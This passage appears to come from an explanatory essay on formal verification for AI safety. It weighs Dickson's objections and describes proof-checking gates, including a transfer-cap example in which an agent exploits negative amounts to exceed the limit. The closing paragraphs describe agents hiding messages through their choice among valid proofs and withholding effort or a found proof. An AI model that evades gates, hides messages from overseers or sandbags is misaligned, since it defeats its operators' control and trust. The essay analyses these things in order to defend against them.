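The objection applies fully to a promise that a machine will never cause harm. It applies less to a bound relative to a stated model, which is what the formula above expresses and what engineers rely on for bridges. Dickson accepts that such estimates are useful but doubts that they are enough here. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect adversaries, who can search for the one situation in which the model is wrong, so a failure rate from ordinary operation is a poor guide.

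Dickson's second argument is about complexity. To prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce anything harmful, he argues, one would have to simulate years of a new virus's behaviour in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require measuring the body's starting state, and a scan of one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Developers trying to rule out misinformation from a chatbot would not even know whose mind to model, and a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

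In a critical reply published with the essay, a reader calls this a straw man. The reader finds Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro uncharitable but "somewhat reasonably" aimed, and objects that he treats the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues as the same proposal without engaging with its details. The reader also quotes narrower goals from this literature, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

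Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different theorems. A synthesiser that compares every order with a list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body. Its rule is exact, so a proof that it follows the rule is quite feasible. But it would not recognise a new pathogen, and a customer might evade it by ordering a known one in short pieces from several suppliers. To exclude all harmful DNA, the designers would need the biology that Dickson describes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* agrees with him, and compares this requirement to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

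Progress in AI has weakened another of Dickson's arguments. He expected that only superintelligence would help much with formal verification, and that it would come too late to matter. AI at the level of human experts, he reasoned, would merely add to the millions of hours that experts have already spent. ARIA's plan relies on agents that exist now. But Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proofs, and his main doubt was about models and measurements. Writing proofs quickly doesn't reveal how an unknown virus behaves. Defenders of the proposals answer that the past is a poor guide because future AI will bring both stronger mathematics and more dangerous adversaries. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that adequate models will arrive in time.

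His last objection is that a customer has no simple way to confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in a proof, down to every wire. A customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. This is less of a problem for interface specifications than for proofs about a whole AI system, because a company that rents a model can run the gate on its own computers. The company then needs to inspect only the gate and the systems beneath it, however little it knows about the model.

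### When the output must be a proof

In one setting, a gate can settle whether the agent's work is correct. A person writes down a theorem in a language such as Lean, and the gate accepts the agent's output only if the proof checker confirms that it proves that theorem. The guarantee has the same form as Moon and Varshney's:

for every text *s* that the model could produce, if the checker accepts *s* as a proof of *T*, then *T* follows from the axioms.

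This holds, provided the checker works correctly, even if a misaligned model wrote the proof and no person can follow it. The checker applies fixed rules to each step, so it doesn't have to judge what the model intended or have the skill that finding a proof can take. The operator must prevent the agent from changing the theorem, its definitions or the list of permitted axioms. Otherwise the agent could assume what it has to prove, or redefine a word in the theorem.

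Programs can come with such proofs too. For the code that enforces the daily cap, the theorem might be:

if allow(total, amount) is true, then total + amount ≤ 500.

The flawed version, which tests only whether total is at most 500, cannot be proved correct because the values 450 and 400 are a counterexample. No gate on file edits could catch this subtle flaw, but the proof check does because somebody specified what the code must do.

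That statement may still be the wrong one to prove. A function that refuses every transfer satisfies the theorem, so the operator needs a second theorem, that allow is true whenever total + amount is at most 500. The two theorems together still leave a gap if amounts can be negative. Suppose Ana has received 450 and the agent proposes a transfer of −400. The function correctly allows it. If the gate adds −400 to the total before the bank rejects the payment, the recorded total falls to 50, and the agent can send Ana another 450, bringing what she has received to 900 while both theorems remain true.

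With a checked proof, reviewers can examine the proved statement and its assumptions instead of the code. This is often a large gain, because a statement can be far shorter than the code and easier to examine carefully. For example, Proofcraft's (2026) announcement of seL4's confidentiality proof links to a list of the proof's assumptions.

A valid proof can also come with properties that nobody specified. The proved program may run slowly or reveal a secret through its running time, and an agent that can choose among many valid proofs can hide a message in its choice. The method also has limited reach, since nobody can write a theorem whose proof would show that a piece of career advice is good. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because systems restricted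 to producing verified software would not be competitive.

An agent can also withhold effort without violating the specification. If it returns no proof after a week, the checker has nothing to check. The theorem may be false or too hard for the model, or the model may have found a proof and withheld it.
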